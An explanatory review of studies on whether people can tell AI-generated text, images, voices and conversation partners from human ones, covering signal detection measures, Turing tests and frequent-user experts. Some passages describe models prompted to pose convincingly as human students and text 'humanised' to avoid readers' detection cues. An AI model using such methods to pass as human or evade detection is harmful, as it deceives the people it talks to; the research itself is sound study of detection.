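# Does exposure to AI erode people's ability to tell it from humans?

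## What does it mean to tell AI from humans, and how is it measured?

Telling AI from humans means judging whether a text, an image, a voice or a conversation partner comes from an AI system or a person. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is the person. Machines lost this game for decades, until the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. Systems that generate images, voices and video appeared around the same time, and people now encounter AI output every day, often without knowing it.

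People mostly do badly in formal tests. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy clustered around 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The full range was 28% to 100%, but the extremes come from two tiny panels, one of 20 university instructors judging translations and one of two poetry critics.

Those figures don't establish how exposure to AI affects the people who take the tests. Someone who reads chatbot prose all day might get better at recognizing it. Or exposure might make AI prose seem normal, or make everything seem suspect, including human work. These effects involve different quantities, which a percentage of correct answers combines.

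### Being able to tell, and thinking to ask

Ability is how well a person separates AI items from human ones. Wariness is how readily a person considers that AI may be behind something, whether or not they can then recognise it. A person can easily have one without the other. A teacher may be excellent at picking out chatbot essays but never consider that AI might have written a charity's request for money. Someone else may suspect AI in every tidy paragraph they read online but be right no more often than chance.

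Most experiments measure prompted detection, in which participants know that some of the items are AI and are asked to say which. People rarely get that prompt in daily life. Unprompted detection means noticing AI without being asked to look for it, so people must be wary enough to check before their ability to tell the difference can help. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, faced an unprompted case in December 2025. It halted trains after a minor earthquake because a social media account had posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. The false alarm delayed 32 services, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026).

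It is hard to say how much prompting people to consider that they may be talking to AI affects their accuracy, but one small experiment gives a rough idea. Kober and colleagues, in a study summarised by Ramos, had women chat by text with either a person or a chatbot. Participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. The sample was 21 people, so the true gap could be much smaller. Even the unwarned participants were eventually asked for a verdict, so the study did not measure how often people detect AI without being asked.

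Measuring wariness without prompting it requires looking at what people bring up themselves. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, used a language model to score 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. In 4.4% of them, the reviewer voiced suspicion that AI had written the book. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and 5.7% for gardening books. These figures measure only wariness, because nobody knows which of the books AI wrote. Some reviewers also use "AI-generated" as an insult for bland prose, and readers who kept their suspicions to themselves are not counted.

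### Three kinds of exposure

"Exposure" covers three very different experiences. Own use means using AI tools oneself, as when a student asks a chatbot for a draft and so knows where the draft came from. Passive encounter means coming across AI content or agents in daily life, usually without learning afterwards what they were. Feedback training means deliberate practice in which people are told the right answer after each judgement.

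These kinds of exposure differ in whether the person finds out what was AI and what was human. Learning to sort two kinds of thing is much easier with labelled examples. People who use AI themselves see plenty of text they know is AI, but most of it comes from one or two generators answering their own sort of request, and they have to get an idea of human writing from somewhere else. Feedback training can provide labelled examples of both. Passive encounters provide hardly any labels. Someone who scrolls past two hundred synthetic faces and takes them all for photographs has had no chance to learn how synthetic faces differ from real ones, and may even have absorbed them into a sense of what real faces look like.

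Passive encounter can still change expectations, because people don't need to know which items were AI to conclude that many of them were. Based on how learning usually works, own use and feedback training may mostly affect ability, while passive encounter may mostly affect wariness, but this is a guess that needs testing.

### Hits, false alarms and what lies behind them

Signal detection theory is a standard method in psychology for separating how well people discriminate from which answer they lean towards. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out its formulas.

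Suppose a person sees items one at a time and answers "AI" or "human" to each. The hit rate is the share of AI items the person calls AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human items the person calls AI. Signal detection theory assumes that every item seems AI-made to some degree. AI items seem more so on average, but the two distributions overlap because some human essays feel robotic and some chatbot essays feel human. The person picks a cut-off and answers "AI" to every item above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The person can raise the hit rate while lowering the false-alarm rate only if the two distributions overlap less.

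Sensitivity (d′, pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two spreads. The criterion (c) is how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point between them.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% of it lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. A person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2, and a person who cannot tell at all has a d′ of 0. A c of 0 means no leaning. Negative values mean a readiness to say "AI", positive values a readiness to say "human". (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning, so it pays to check.)

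A hypothetical person takes the same kind of test twice, a year apart, with equal numbers of AI and human items each time.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 42% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 69% |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| c | 0 | −0.32 |

On the first test, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(30%) is −0.52, a distance of 1.05 when calculated from unrounded values. On the second, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(42%) is −0.20, so the distance is almost the same and the person is no better at telling AI from humans. But the average of the two values has risen from 0 to 0.32. Because c is the negative of that average, it has fallen from 0 to −0.32, which means the person has become more suspicious.

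A careless test could make the same change look like an improvement or a decline, depending on the share of items that really are AI, called the base rate. Accuracy would have risen from 70% to 80% with only AI items and to 78% with nine AI items in every ten, but fallen to 58% with only human items. Outside the laboratory, the base rate also affects how far one can trust a verdict of "AI".

The distinction also affects which remedies work. Factory quality inspectors catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that this is usually because the inspectors' cut-off for calling an item faulty drifts. Employers found remedies for this drift that would have failed if the inspectors had been losing the ability to see the faults.

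*Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) reports its results in this form. Participants judged 18 videos each, with an average accuracy of 62%, a mean d′ of 0.66 and a mean c of 0.024. The group as a whole favored neither answer. Individuals did lean one way or the other, with a standard deviation of 0.41 in c, but a fair part of that spread must be chance because each person judged only 18 videos.

d′ is independent of the cut-off only if both spreads are bell-shaped and equally wide. Plain "AI" or "human" answers can't show whether this holds, so participants would have to rate their certainty on a scale. If a test mixes crude fakes with excellent ones, the AI spread may well be wider, and then a change in suspicion alone can produce a small change in d′. Short tests raise another problem, because a participant who catches every AI item has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The common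 fix is to add half a hit and half a false alarm to everyone's counts, and one to the number of items of each kind.

### No trace, or a trace that people miss

A d′ near zero can occur because the item carries no usable trace of its origin, so no observer could do better than guess, or because the observer misses a trace that is there. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and reports an experiment designed to measure them separately. The distinction matters for exposure because practice can help only if there is a usable trace to learn to detect.

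A rough way to check whether conversations contain a trace of the AI is to give the same material to another judge. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 557 pairs of conversations, each pair made up of one with a person and one with an AI. The pairs came from the live experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). The human interrogators had picked out the person 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, reached 89.4% from the transcripts, so most of those conversations did contain a trace. A simple classifier using word frequencies got only 47%, so the trace was not a matter of favourite words.

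People could not necessarily have found the trace by trying harder, because GPTZero uses statistics about how probable the wording is under a language model, which no reader can compute by eye. Some of the AI systems had instructions to pose as an introverted, internet-savvy student. Human accuracy was 39.9% against those systems, which is worse than guessing, and 68.5% against the systems without the role. GPTZero did about equally well on both. The role seems to have removed the traces that people rely on and left the statistical ones in place. Practice might therefore help people use some of the "missed" information, but probably never all of it.

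### Test formats and their blind spots

Judging one item at a time is the format that yields both d′ and c, but c depends on what participants believe about the test. Someone who assumes that half the items are AI will set a cut-off to match, and may set a very different one outside the laboratory. A negative c in the laboratory is a bias towards answering "AI" among people who already know to expect AI, so it is at best loosely related to everyday wariness.

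In a forced choice, participants see one AI item and one human item together and pick the one that seems more like AI, so no cut-off is involved. The format measures sensitivity well but can't measure suspicion. Zhao and colleagues used it and report a c, but theirs captures a preference for the first or second answer on the screen. Forced choice is also easier than judging one item at a time. By Stanislaw and Todorov's conversion, the expected share of correct choices is the proportion of the bell curve below d′/√2. The invented person above, with a d′ of 1.05, would get about 77% right in a forced choice and 70% one item at a time, even though their ability is the same in both.

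Even the wording of the question affects the measured result. With answers written by GPT-5, Zhao and colleagues found a d′ of 0.77 when they asked people to find the AI answer in a pair and 0.27 when they asked for the human one, although identifying either answer also identifies the other.

Live conversation comes closest to Turing's game. In Jones and Bergen's study, 284 participants took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. The interrogator messaged a person and an AI side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then made a forced choice about which was human. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to a single partner, can compare that partner only with a memory of how people behave, and may err by judging every partner to be human.

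In a live test, the judges produce their own evidence, so a single score combines skill at asking questions with skill at judging the answers. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games. Those who did best said something bizarre to see how the other party would respond, or typed known tricks for derailing chatbots. Hager and colleagues point out that conversations with such interrogators may contain more clues than ordinary ones, in which nobody suspects anything.

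How the machine is set up matters at least as much. Interrogators took the model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games when it played the student role, but in only 36% when it had just brief instructions to convince them it was human. The claim that people cannot tell GPT-4.5 from a person therefore holds only with the first prompt. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could tell machines from humans at all. They still took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time.

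Most tests force an answer, so people who have no idea must guess. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a live Turing test in Finland, allowed judges to stay undecided. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Across all 178 judgements made as the conversations went on, 24% were undecided. Judges were therefore more willing to decide by the end, but only about half of the verdicts they reached were correct. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) offered "Not sure" to people who had worked with human and AI teammates, and left those answers out of the calculation of d′. This is reasonable, as there is no obvious way to score them, but the resulting d′ describes only the cases in which people felt able to answer. If exposure mainly made people less sure of themselves, this measure could miss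 it.

### What would show that exposure changes ability

If people scored worse in 2026 than in 2023, the cause could be three more years of exposure, three more years of improvement in the generators, or both. To tell whether exposure hurts or helps, a study has to hold the generator fixed by having people with different amounts of exposure judge the same AI items, mixed with the same human items. It also has to compare both their sensitivity (d′) and their response bias (c).

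Surveys of users give partial evidence about the effect of exposure. Jones and Bergen asked participants how often they use chatbots and compared the answers with performance on the same material, as did Zhao and colleagues. But people choose how much they use chatbots, so heavy users may differ in other ways, such as being younger or more curious about technology. People with a sharp eye for prose may also take to chatbots sooner, in which case the ability came before the use. Self-reports also miss most passive exposure, since people cannot count what they did not notice.

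Random assignment deals with this. An experimenter could give half the volunteers a chatbot for three months, keep the other half away from it, and then test everyone on new items from a single generator. Keeping people from passively encountering AI output would be much harder, perhaps impossible by now for anyone with a phone.

Short courses are easier to study. Kamali and colleagues tested a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of AI images. They divided their real and AI-generated images into two sets and randomly assigned US intelligence analysts to two groups. One group judged set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group judged the sets in the opposite order. Each image was therefore judged both by people who had taken the lesson and by people who hadn't, so a difference in difficulty between the sets can't be mistaken for learning. The lesson's slides showed 50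 AI images and only 7 real ones, which could have taught the analysts to say "AI" more often, so the researchers computed both sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). Sensitivity rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved by −0.12, which was too small to distinguish from chance with 32 analysts.

The paper's reported gain in accuracy, 9 percentage points, looks too high. It is the interaction term of a regression, which in this design includes the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The coefficients in the paper's table imply that accuracy rose from about 72% to 78% on set A and from about 68% to 73% on set B, a gain of five or six points. The study also had no control group that went without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from having already judged 40 images.

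## Are people getting worse at it, or is AI getting better at passing?

*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that US adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For images from models released since 2025, the figure is only 54%. This fall of 17 percentage points doesn't show that people are losing the ability, because the analysis groups images by the generator that made them, and better generators could account for the whole fall.

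Read literally, both figures are hit rates, so they also depend on how readily people say "AI". If people judged both kinds of image against the same real photographs, the false-alarm rate is the same for both and cancels out of the change in sensitivity (d′). Since z(71%) is 0.55 and z(54%) is 0.10, d′ would have fallen by 0.45 whatever the false-alarm rate was. The remaining sensitivity does depend on that rate. A 54% hit rate is pure guessing if people also call 54% of real photographs AI, but if they call only 30% of them AI, d′ is still about 0.6.

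### Several generators, one audience

A direct way to measure how much of the decline is due to the generators is to show the same people output from several of them in one sitting. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas asked 104 people to classify 25 real and 25 AI-generated pictures of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The AI pictures came from five leading generators. According to Ramos's review, participants recognised 63.7% of the AI pictures overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. If each generator supplied five pictures, the average for the other four was about 72%.

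That is a gap of more than 40 points between generators, more than twice the drop in Das's figures, and participants had no time to lose any ability between one picture and the next. The study doesn't specifically compare old generators with new ones, and it left out pictures of people, so participants couldn't use malformed hands or odd faces as clues. Still, the choice of generator can clearly change a detection score by more than the decline that needs explaining.

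The choice of pictures matters too. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports an average accuracy of 54% among 165 users of a web quiz, but deliberately filled the quiz with difficult cases, including carefully picked Midjourney images. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, found 62% in a much larger online quiz, with about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people. Putting the two in order of date would produce a trend that means nothing. (It isn't obvious which quiz is more realistic. Someone who posts an AI picture online has usually thrown away the bad attempts first, so a hand-picked set may be closer to what people come across.)

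Repeating a survey every year doesn't separate the two explanations if the images change along with the respondents. One example is *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* by Conjointly, a survey company that ran studies in June 2023, October 2024 and September 2025. The last study showed 301 US adults six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which didn't exist at the time of the first study. Any change in accuracy between those two studies could therefore come from the respondents, the generators or both.

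### Short answers from GPT-4 and GPT-5

For text, Zhao and colleagues measured both how well people could tell AI answers from human ones and how distinguishable the two were. Judges read a story from Strange Stories, a psychological test of how well people understand things like deception, irony and misunderstanding, and then two answers to the same question about it. One answer came from a person and the other from a GPT model that hadn't been told to imitate a human. The researchers kept only correct answers, so judges couldn't identify the AI by its failure to understand the story. GPT-4's answers had 1,904 judges, and GPT-5's had another 1,920. Each judge made one choice, looking for either the AI answer or the human one.

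| | GPT-4's answers | GPT-5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for the AI answer (d′) | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| People looking for the human answer (d′) | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| The same GPT model looking for the AI answer (d′) | 0.79 | 2.09 |
| The same GPT model looking for the human answer (d′) | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| Statistical model (pairs sorted correctly) | 98.3% | 92.5% |

People were correct about three-quarters of the time against GPT-4. Against GPT-5, they were correct about two-thirds of the time when they looked for the AI answer, but only about 55% of the time when they looked for the human one.

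The statistical model predicts which answer is human from 12 features of the text, including length, typing errors, punctuation and repetition. Its mistakes rose from about 2 in 119 pairs to about 9 in 120, so the differences between human and AI answers shrank a little between the two generations. Most of those differences remained, but people failed to use them.

But the signs of AI writing had changed between the two experiments. GPT-4's answers stood out mainly because they were longer than the human ones. GPT-5's were not reliably longer, but they had denser punctuation and lacked typing errors. People still treated length as a sign of AI. A reader who judged by length alone in both experiments would have done well in the first and little better than guessing in the second. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people were using rules of thumb suited to earlier models. That fits the data,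 but the researchers did not follow anyone over time, and some people may have expected a machine to be wordy before they ever read a chatbot's answer.

An alignment score measures the mismatch by comparing the weight people give each feature with the weight they should give it. The score runs from −1 (completely reversed) to 1 (a perfect match). Among people looking for the AI answer, it fell from 0.78 with GPT-4 to 0.62 with GPT-5. Among those looking for the human answer, it fell from 0.70 to 0.35. People also became less aware of which features they were using. When they looked for GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned in their explanations overlapped with the ones that predicted their choices no more than expected by chance.

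The researchers based the 12 features on the reasons human and AI judges gave for their choices, so a reader can, in principle, notice each of them. This makes a stronger case that people miss available information than GPTZero's success with the Turing test transcripts does. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to people, because the researchers fitted the statistical model to pairs whose authors they knew, while each person made one choice with no examples to learn from. Punctuation density is also much harder to judge at a glance than length.

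GPT-5 had no labelled examples in the task either, and as a judge it came close to the highest possible score. A flawless judge would have got only about 2.56, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of answers from just four judgements in each order and corrected for perfect scores. GPT-5 was judging its own writing, but that alone doesn't explain its score, because GPT-4 was also judging its own writing and did worse than people. When GPT-4 had to find the human answer, it did worse than guessing because it took the longer answer to be the human one.

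The researchers also collected new human answers for the comparison with GPT-5. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from differences in the human answers, either by chance or because people have begun to write more like chatbots.

The judges also reported how often they used chatbots, which allows a rough check on whether using them weakens the ability to tell AI from humans. Zhao and colleagues compared people who used chatbots at most a few times a month with people who used them at least a few times a week. With GPT-4's answers, sensitivity did not vary systematically with use. With GPT-5's answers, frequent users did better when looking for the AI answer, but not when looking for the human one. In that first task, they did not rely on length, and they correctly interpreted punctuation and typing errors.

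Frequent chatbot users had an advantage in only one of four comparisons, which is weak evidence that use helps, especially since people choose how much to use a chatbot. The evidence against harm is stronger, because frequent users did not do reliably worse in any of the four. The results may differ between the two tasks because people who use a chatbot every day learn how AI writes but don't learn more about how strangers write. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why use made no difference with GPT-4, where length may have been such an easy cue that nobody needed the practice.

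### Five minutes of conversation

In a live conversation, people can look for signs that they are talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen's Turing test, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, ran to 1,023 games, typically of eight messages in a little over four minutes. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator, against machines of very different strength. One round was against a weak opponent, either ELIZA or OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one was against a stronger model that had only brief instructions to pass as human. The other two were against models playing the introverted student, one against GPT-4.5 and one against Meta's LLaMa-3.1.

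The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took the machine for the human. The researchers ran the experiment first with psychology undergraduates and then with participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

| | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, student role | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1, student role | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 28% | 42% |
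| LLaMa-3.1, brief instructions | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, interrogators correctly identified the real person in nearly 80% of games against GPT-4o, but in only 27% against GPT-4.5 playing a student. Both results came from the same short session, so years of exposure can't explain any of the gap.

AI has got better at passing partly because the models have improved and partly because people have got better at instructing them. With the same kind of brief instructions, interrogators took GPT-4o for the human in 21% of games and GPT-4.5 in 36%, a difference of 15 points. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a student added another 37 points, bringing it to 73%. Jones and Bergen chose that role after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so the 73% is the result of a search for the most convincing role.

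GPT-4o did no better at passing as human than ELIZA, a program about sixty years older. Perhaps the interrogators knew ChatGPT's polite, thorough manner well enough to spot it at once, while ELIZA was too terse and strange to have that manner. If so, familiarity with chatbots helped them here. The survey at the end of the experiment doesn't support this explanation, since neither the interrogators' use of chatbots nor their knowledge of language models predicted accuracy in either group. But each person gave only four verdicts, so the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

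The difference between the two groups makes it hard to infer a trend from separate studies. Prolific participants mistook each of the six machines for a human more often than the undergraduates did, by 21 points in the case of LLaMa-3.1 with brief instructions. They may have been poorer judges, or the undergraduates may have had an easier task because the human they talked to was a student at the same university and could discuss the same courses. Whatever the reason, two groups facing nearly identical machines differed by more than the whole decline in Das's image figures.

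Jones and Bergen mention earlier tests in the same three-party format, in which interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time. The gaps within Jones and Bergen's own sessions suggest that differences in the machines and their instructions could account for most of the fall to 27%. OpenAI has released GPT-5 and other models since GPT-4.5, but the result for GPT-4o shows that a newer model won't necessarily do better in the same role.

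### Worse than guessing

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. They would have picked it in about half if they had guessed at random, so something in the conversations misled them.

Psychologists have found a similar effect with pictures of faces, called AI hyperrealism, in which people judge synthetic faces to be real more often than they judge real faces to be real. A reluctance to answer "AI" is easily mistaken for this effect. Ramos's review includes a study by Sarno and colleagues in which 166 US adults recognised AI faces at a rate below chance. People who can't tell the difference but usually answer "real" would produce this result, as would people who can tell fairly well but need strong evidence before they answer "AI". The 29% for FLUX.1-dev is ambiguous in the same way. Strictly, hyperrealism requires people to call AI faces "AI" less often than they call real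 faces "AI". The hit rate is then below the false-alarm rate, and d′ is negative. The result for GPT-4.5 doesn't have this ambiguity because it comes from a forced choice.

Hyperrealism looks more like erosion than any other finding about detection does. Years of seeing synthetic faces might shift people's sense of what a normal face looks like, until synthetic faces fit it better than real ones do. But hyperrealism could also arise without exposure. A generator trained on a huge number of photographs may produce unusually typical faces, and people may take typicality as a sign that a face is real. If so, a person who had never seen a synthetic face would make the same mistake.

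If exposure causes the effect, it should be weaker in people who have seen few synthetic faces, and it should grow over the years even if the pictures stay the same. If the generators cause it, people should show it the first time they see synthetic faces, and it should change only when the pictures do. A single test of current faces, however large, can't show which explanation is right.

### Thirty studies and no trend

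Ramos's review covers far more kinds of material than these experiments, and it is the obvious source for the claim that people can no longer tell AI from humans. Ramos found the 30 studies too different to average, so the review counts results instead. Of 34 estimates of accuracy, 8 were reliably above 50% and 1 was reliably below.

The count makes people look worse than they are. Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of raters, regardless of how many items each rater judged. Under that rule, a study with 20 raters counts as better than chance only if they average about 72% or higher, and with two raters no score is high enough. In one study, two experienced raters looked for AI-written personal statements among applications to a physical therapy course. They were 97% and 99% accurate, but the study is not among the eight. The rule makes some sense, because we can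 learn little about other people from a hundred judgements by one person. But it also means that "not reliably above chance" often reflects a tiny sample, and several of the studies had fewer than ten raters.

The results also differ by type of content. All three estimates for voices were reliably above chance, as were three of the seven for images, but only two of the 24 for text. In the voice study with the highest score, 36 Korean listeners were right 75.4% of the time. If people were losing a general ability to detect AI, they might be expected to fail with voices too. A simpler explanation is that voice generators left more detectable signs than text generators did, though three studies are too few to be confident of this.

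Ramos suggests that human accuracy has not improved over time, or at least not fast enough to keep up with more realistic AI. The 30 studies span only two years, which is too short to establish a trend, so the suggestion rests on a comparison with older assessments. If that comparison holds, it would count against erosion. Generators improved a great deal over the period, so people whose accuracy stayed the same must have been getting better at telling AI from humans.

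### How much erosion the decline requires

Changes in AI could account for all of the decline, even if people got no worse at detecting it. Wherever the same people judged several machines, differences between the machines alone produced gaps larger than the fall from 71% to 54% that Das reports for images. Zhao and colleagues used different people for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the texts changed too. Length had been the main cue and stopped working, so readers would have done worse even if their ability had stayed the same.

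This doesn't prove that people's ability has stayed the same. Differences between generators, picture sets and groups of judges would mask a loss of a few points. A gain could also offset the loss, if people became more familiar with AI but also more careless.

Tests with the newest models are particularly unsuitable for detecting a loss of ability. Once people are close to guessing, they would score about 50% whether or not their ability had declined. Erosion would be visible only in tests that use AI output people can still recognise.

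ELIZA could help test whether people are getting worse at telling AI from humans, because the program never improves. Interrogators took it for the human in 31 of 133 games (23%). If a later experiment of the same size and design found a clearly higher share, either the interrogators or the humans they compared it with must have changed. However, the share would need to rise by about ten percentage points to be distinguishable from chance variation, and ELIZA is so crude that people might get much worse at spotting AI before they started mistaking it for a human.

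Early Midjourney images would make a more sensitive test. Researchers could show people today the same images, mixed with the same photographs, that an earlier group judged when the generator was new. If accuracy hadn't changed, the result would still be hard to interpret, because many people have since heard about extra fingers and garbled lettering. They might spot these flaws more easily than the earlier group did but be unable to recognize AI images without them.

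Outdated knowledge and erosion are different problems, although both lower a person's score against a new model. Someone who looks for long answers or malformed hands can still learn and apply a cue, and may only need a newer one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the people who still relied on length when looking for GPT-5's answer were those who seldom used chatbots.

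## Do people who use AI often spot it better?

A few people who regularly use AI to write and edit can recognise its prose almost without error. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. The researchers produced each AI article by giving a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length of a human one. The readers had to explain every verdict, and the researchers didn't tell them which were wrong.

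All nine judged the same first batch of 30 human articles and 30 by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The five who often used AI for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The other four, who never used AI or used it only for other things, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. These averages give a d′ of about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others. Neither group leaned much towards answering "AI" or "human", so the gap reflects a difference in ability rather than in how readily they suspected AI.

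The five frequent users then judged four more batches of 60, for a total of 300 articles. The AI articles in one batch came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those in another came from o1-Pro, a reasoning model OpenAI released during the study. In the other two batches, the researchers tried to disguise the AI articles. For one, they had GPT-4o paraphrase its own text sentence by sentence. For the other, they "humanised" o1-Pro's text by giving the model a guide to the clues the readers used most and telling it to avoid them. The readers' majority verdict was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Of the five detection programs tested, only Pangram, a commercial one, did about as well.

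The table gives each reader's hit rate, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) |
| Reader 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) |
| Reader 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) |
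| Reader 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
| Reader 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) |
| Average | 93% (3%) | 94% (10%) | 95% (4%) | 79% (3%) | 74% (7%) |

Outside an experiment, people usually read alone, so the rows for individual readers matter more than the majority vote. Four of the five readers detected AI articles well throughout. Reader 3 caught 93% of the paraphrased articles, but only 17% of those by o1-Pro and then none of the humanised ones.

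### What the readers looked for

The four readers who didn't use AI for writing relied on plausible rules that failed. They treated any fancy or uncommon word, or any neutral tone, as a sign of AI, so they flagged a lot of ordinary journalism. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true.

The frequent users knew words that the models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and they expected small slips from human writers. Vocabulary came up in 53% of their explanations. They also mentioned lists of exactly three things, vaguely hopeful endings, and quotations in which every expert talks the same way. Only Reader 1 noticed the recurring names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The majority vote probably did so well because the five readers relied on different clues, so three of them seldom missed the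 same AI article.

The failed rules resemble those in older experiments that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023. About 4,600 people judged personal texts such as job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, with 50–52% accuracy, according to Dibia. One of their mistakes, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026), was to take personal pronouns as a sign of a human author. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, add that participants often cited details about family and life experience, or a warm or impersonal tone. But language models can use first-person pronouns and write about family as easily as people can.

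Jakesch's participants seem to have expected AI writing to sound cold, formal and impersonal, and judged by that. Russell's frequent users had learned how ChatGPT really writes, which is much more useful but specific to particular models. Reader 3 seldom mentioned formality until o1-Pro was introduced, then started to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as evidence of a human author, even though o1-Pro used plenty of them. Reader 3 used ChatGPT every day, but that did not prevent the adoption of a bad rule. Other readers found better rules. For instance, they noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while the AI uses alternatives such as "notes" and "explains".

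The readers didn't need experience with a specific generator to spot its articles. Reader 2, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, did worse on Claude's articles. But three others who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of them, more than Reader 5, who had used it.

### How the researchers found their experts

Russell and colleagues chose the frequent users partly by their scores, so the comparison between the two groups is less impressive than it looks. They started with five readers of mixed backgrounds. One, who edited AI text every day, was nearly perfect, and the other four did little better than chance. The researchers then recruited ten more people like the top scorer, all frequent AI users with professional experience in writing or editing. The recruits took a short test of five articles that had fooled most of the original readers. The five recruits who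 judged at least four articles correctly went on to the rest of the batch, and four of them reached the required 90%. Those four and the original top scorer became the "experts".

The experts therefore had to score well on the first batch to be selected. The later batches are a fairer test, because they came after the selection and used new articles. The experts' average scores stayed high on Claude's articles and on the paraphrased ones.

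Of the eleven people with this background, five qualified. If the ten recruits had all been guessing, about two would have passed the short test and almost certainly none would have passed the long one, so something about these people did help. But half of the recruits failed the short test. Although a good reader can fail a test of five hard articles, this result gives no reason to expect a typical frequent user to be nearly perfect.

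It is also unclear which part of the experts' background matters. All five worked with language, as editors, proofreaders, a content writer and a language teacher, and three of them used AI only weekly. One of the four non-experts used AI daily, but worked in finance and operations and didn't use it for writing. Two others were professional writers who had used AI a few times or never. These cases suggest that people need both skill with language and practice with AI text, but this is weak evidence because there were only one or two people in each category.

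### Larger groups of readers

No published study appears to have repeated this design with more readers or newer generators. Several larger studies have asked participants how often they use AI, and most found little or no advantage for frequent users. That includes the Turing tests and the short-answer experiments described earlier.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, predicted that frequent AI users would be better at telling AI text from human text. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. About half of the participants saw the right answer after each pair. The rest, who did not, were correct 55% of the time. The published version, *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, reports no detectable link between frequency of AI use and accuracy in either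 group.

This null result doesn't rule out a sizable effect in either direction. Participants rated their AI use on an eight-point scale. For those who received no feedback, the 95% confidence interval for a single step runs from a 10% fall in the odds of a correct answer to a 15% rise. Over the seven steps across the full scale, that compounds to between half the odds and 2.6 times the odds. If people at one end were right 50% of the time, people at the other end could be right anywhere from 32% to 73% of the time.

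Experienced users also had less evidence to judge from in this task. The passages had about 100 words, while Russell's articles usually had 600 to 800, and a habit such as making every quotation sound alike is harder to notice in a short passage. GPT-4o was also continuing a human text, with instructions to match its style.

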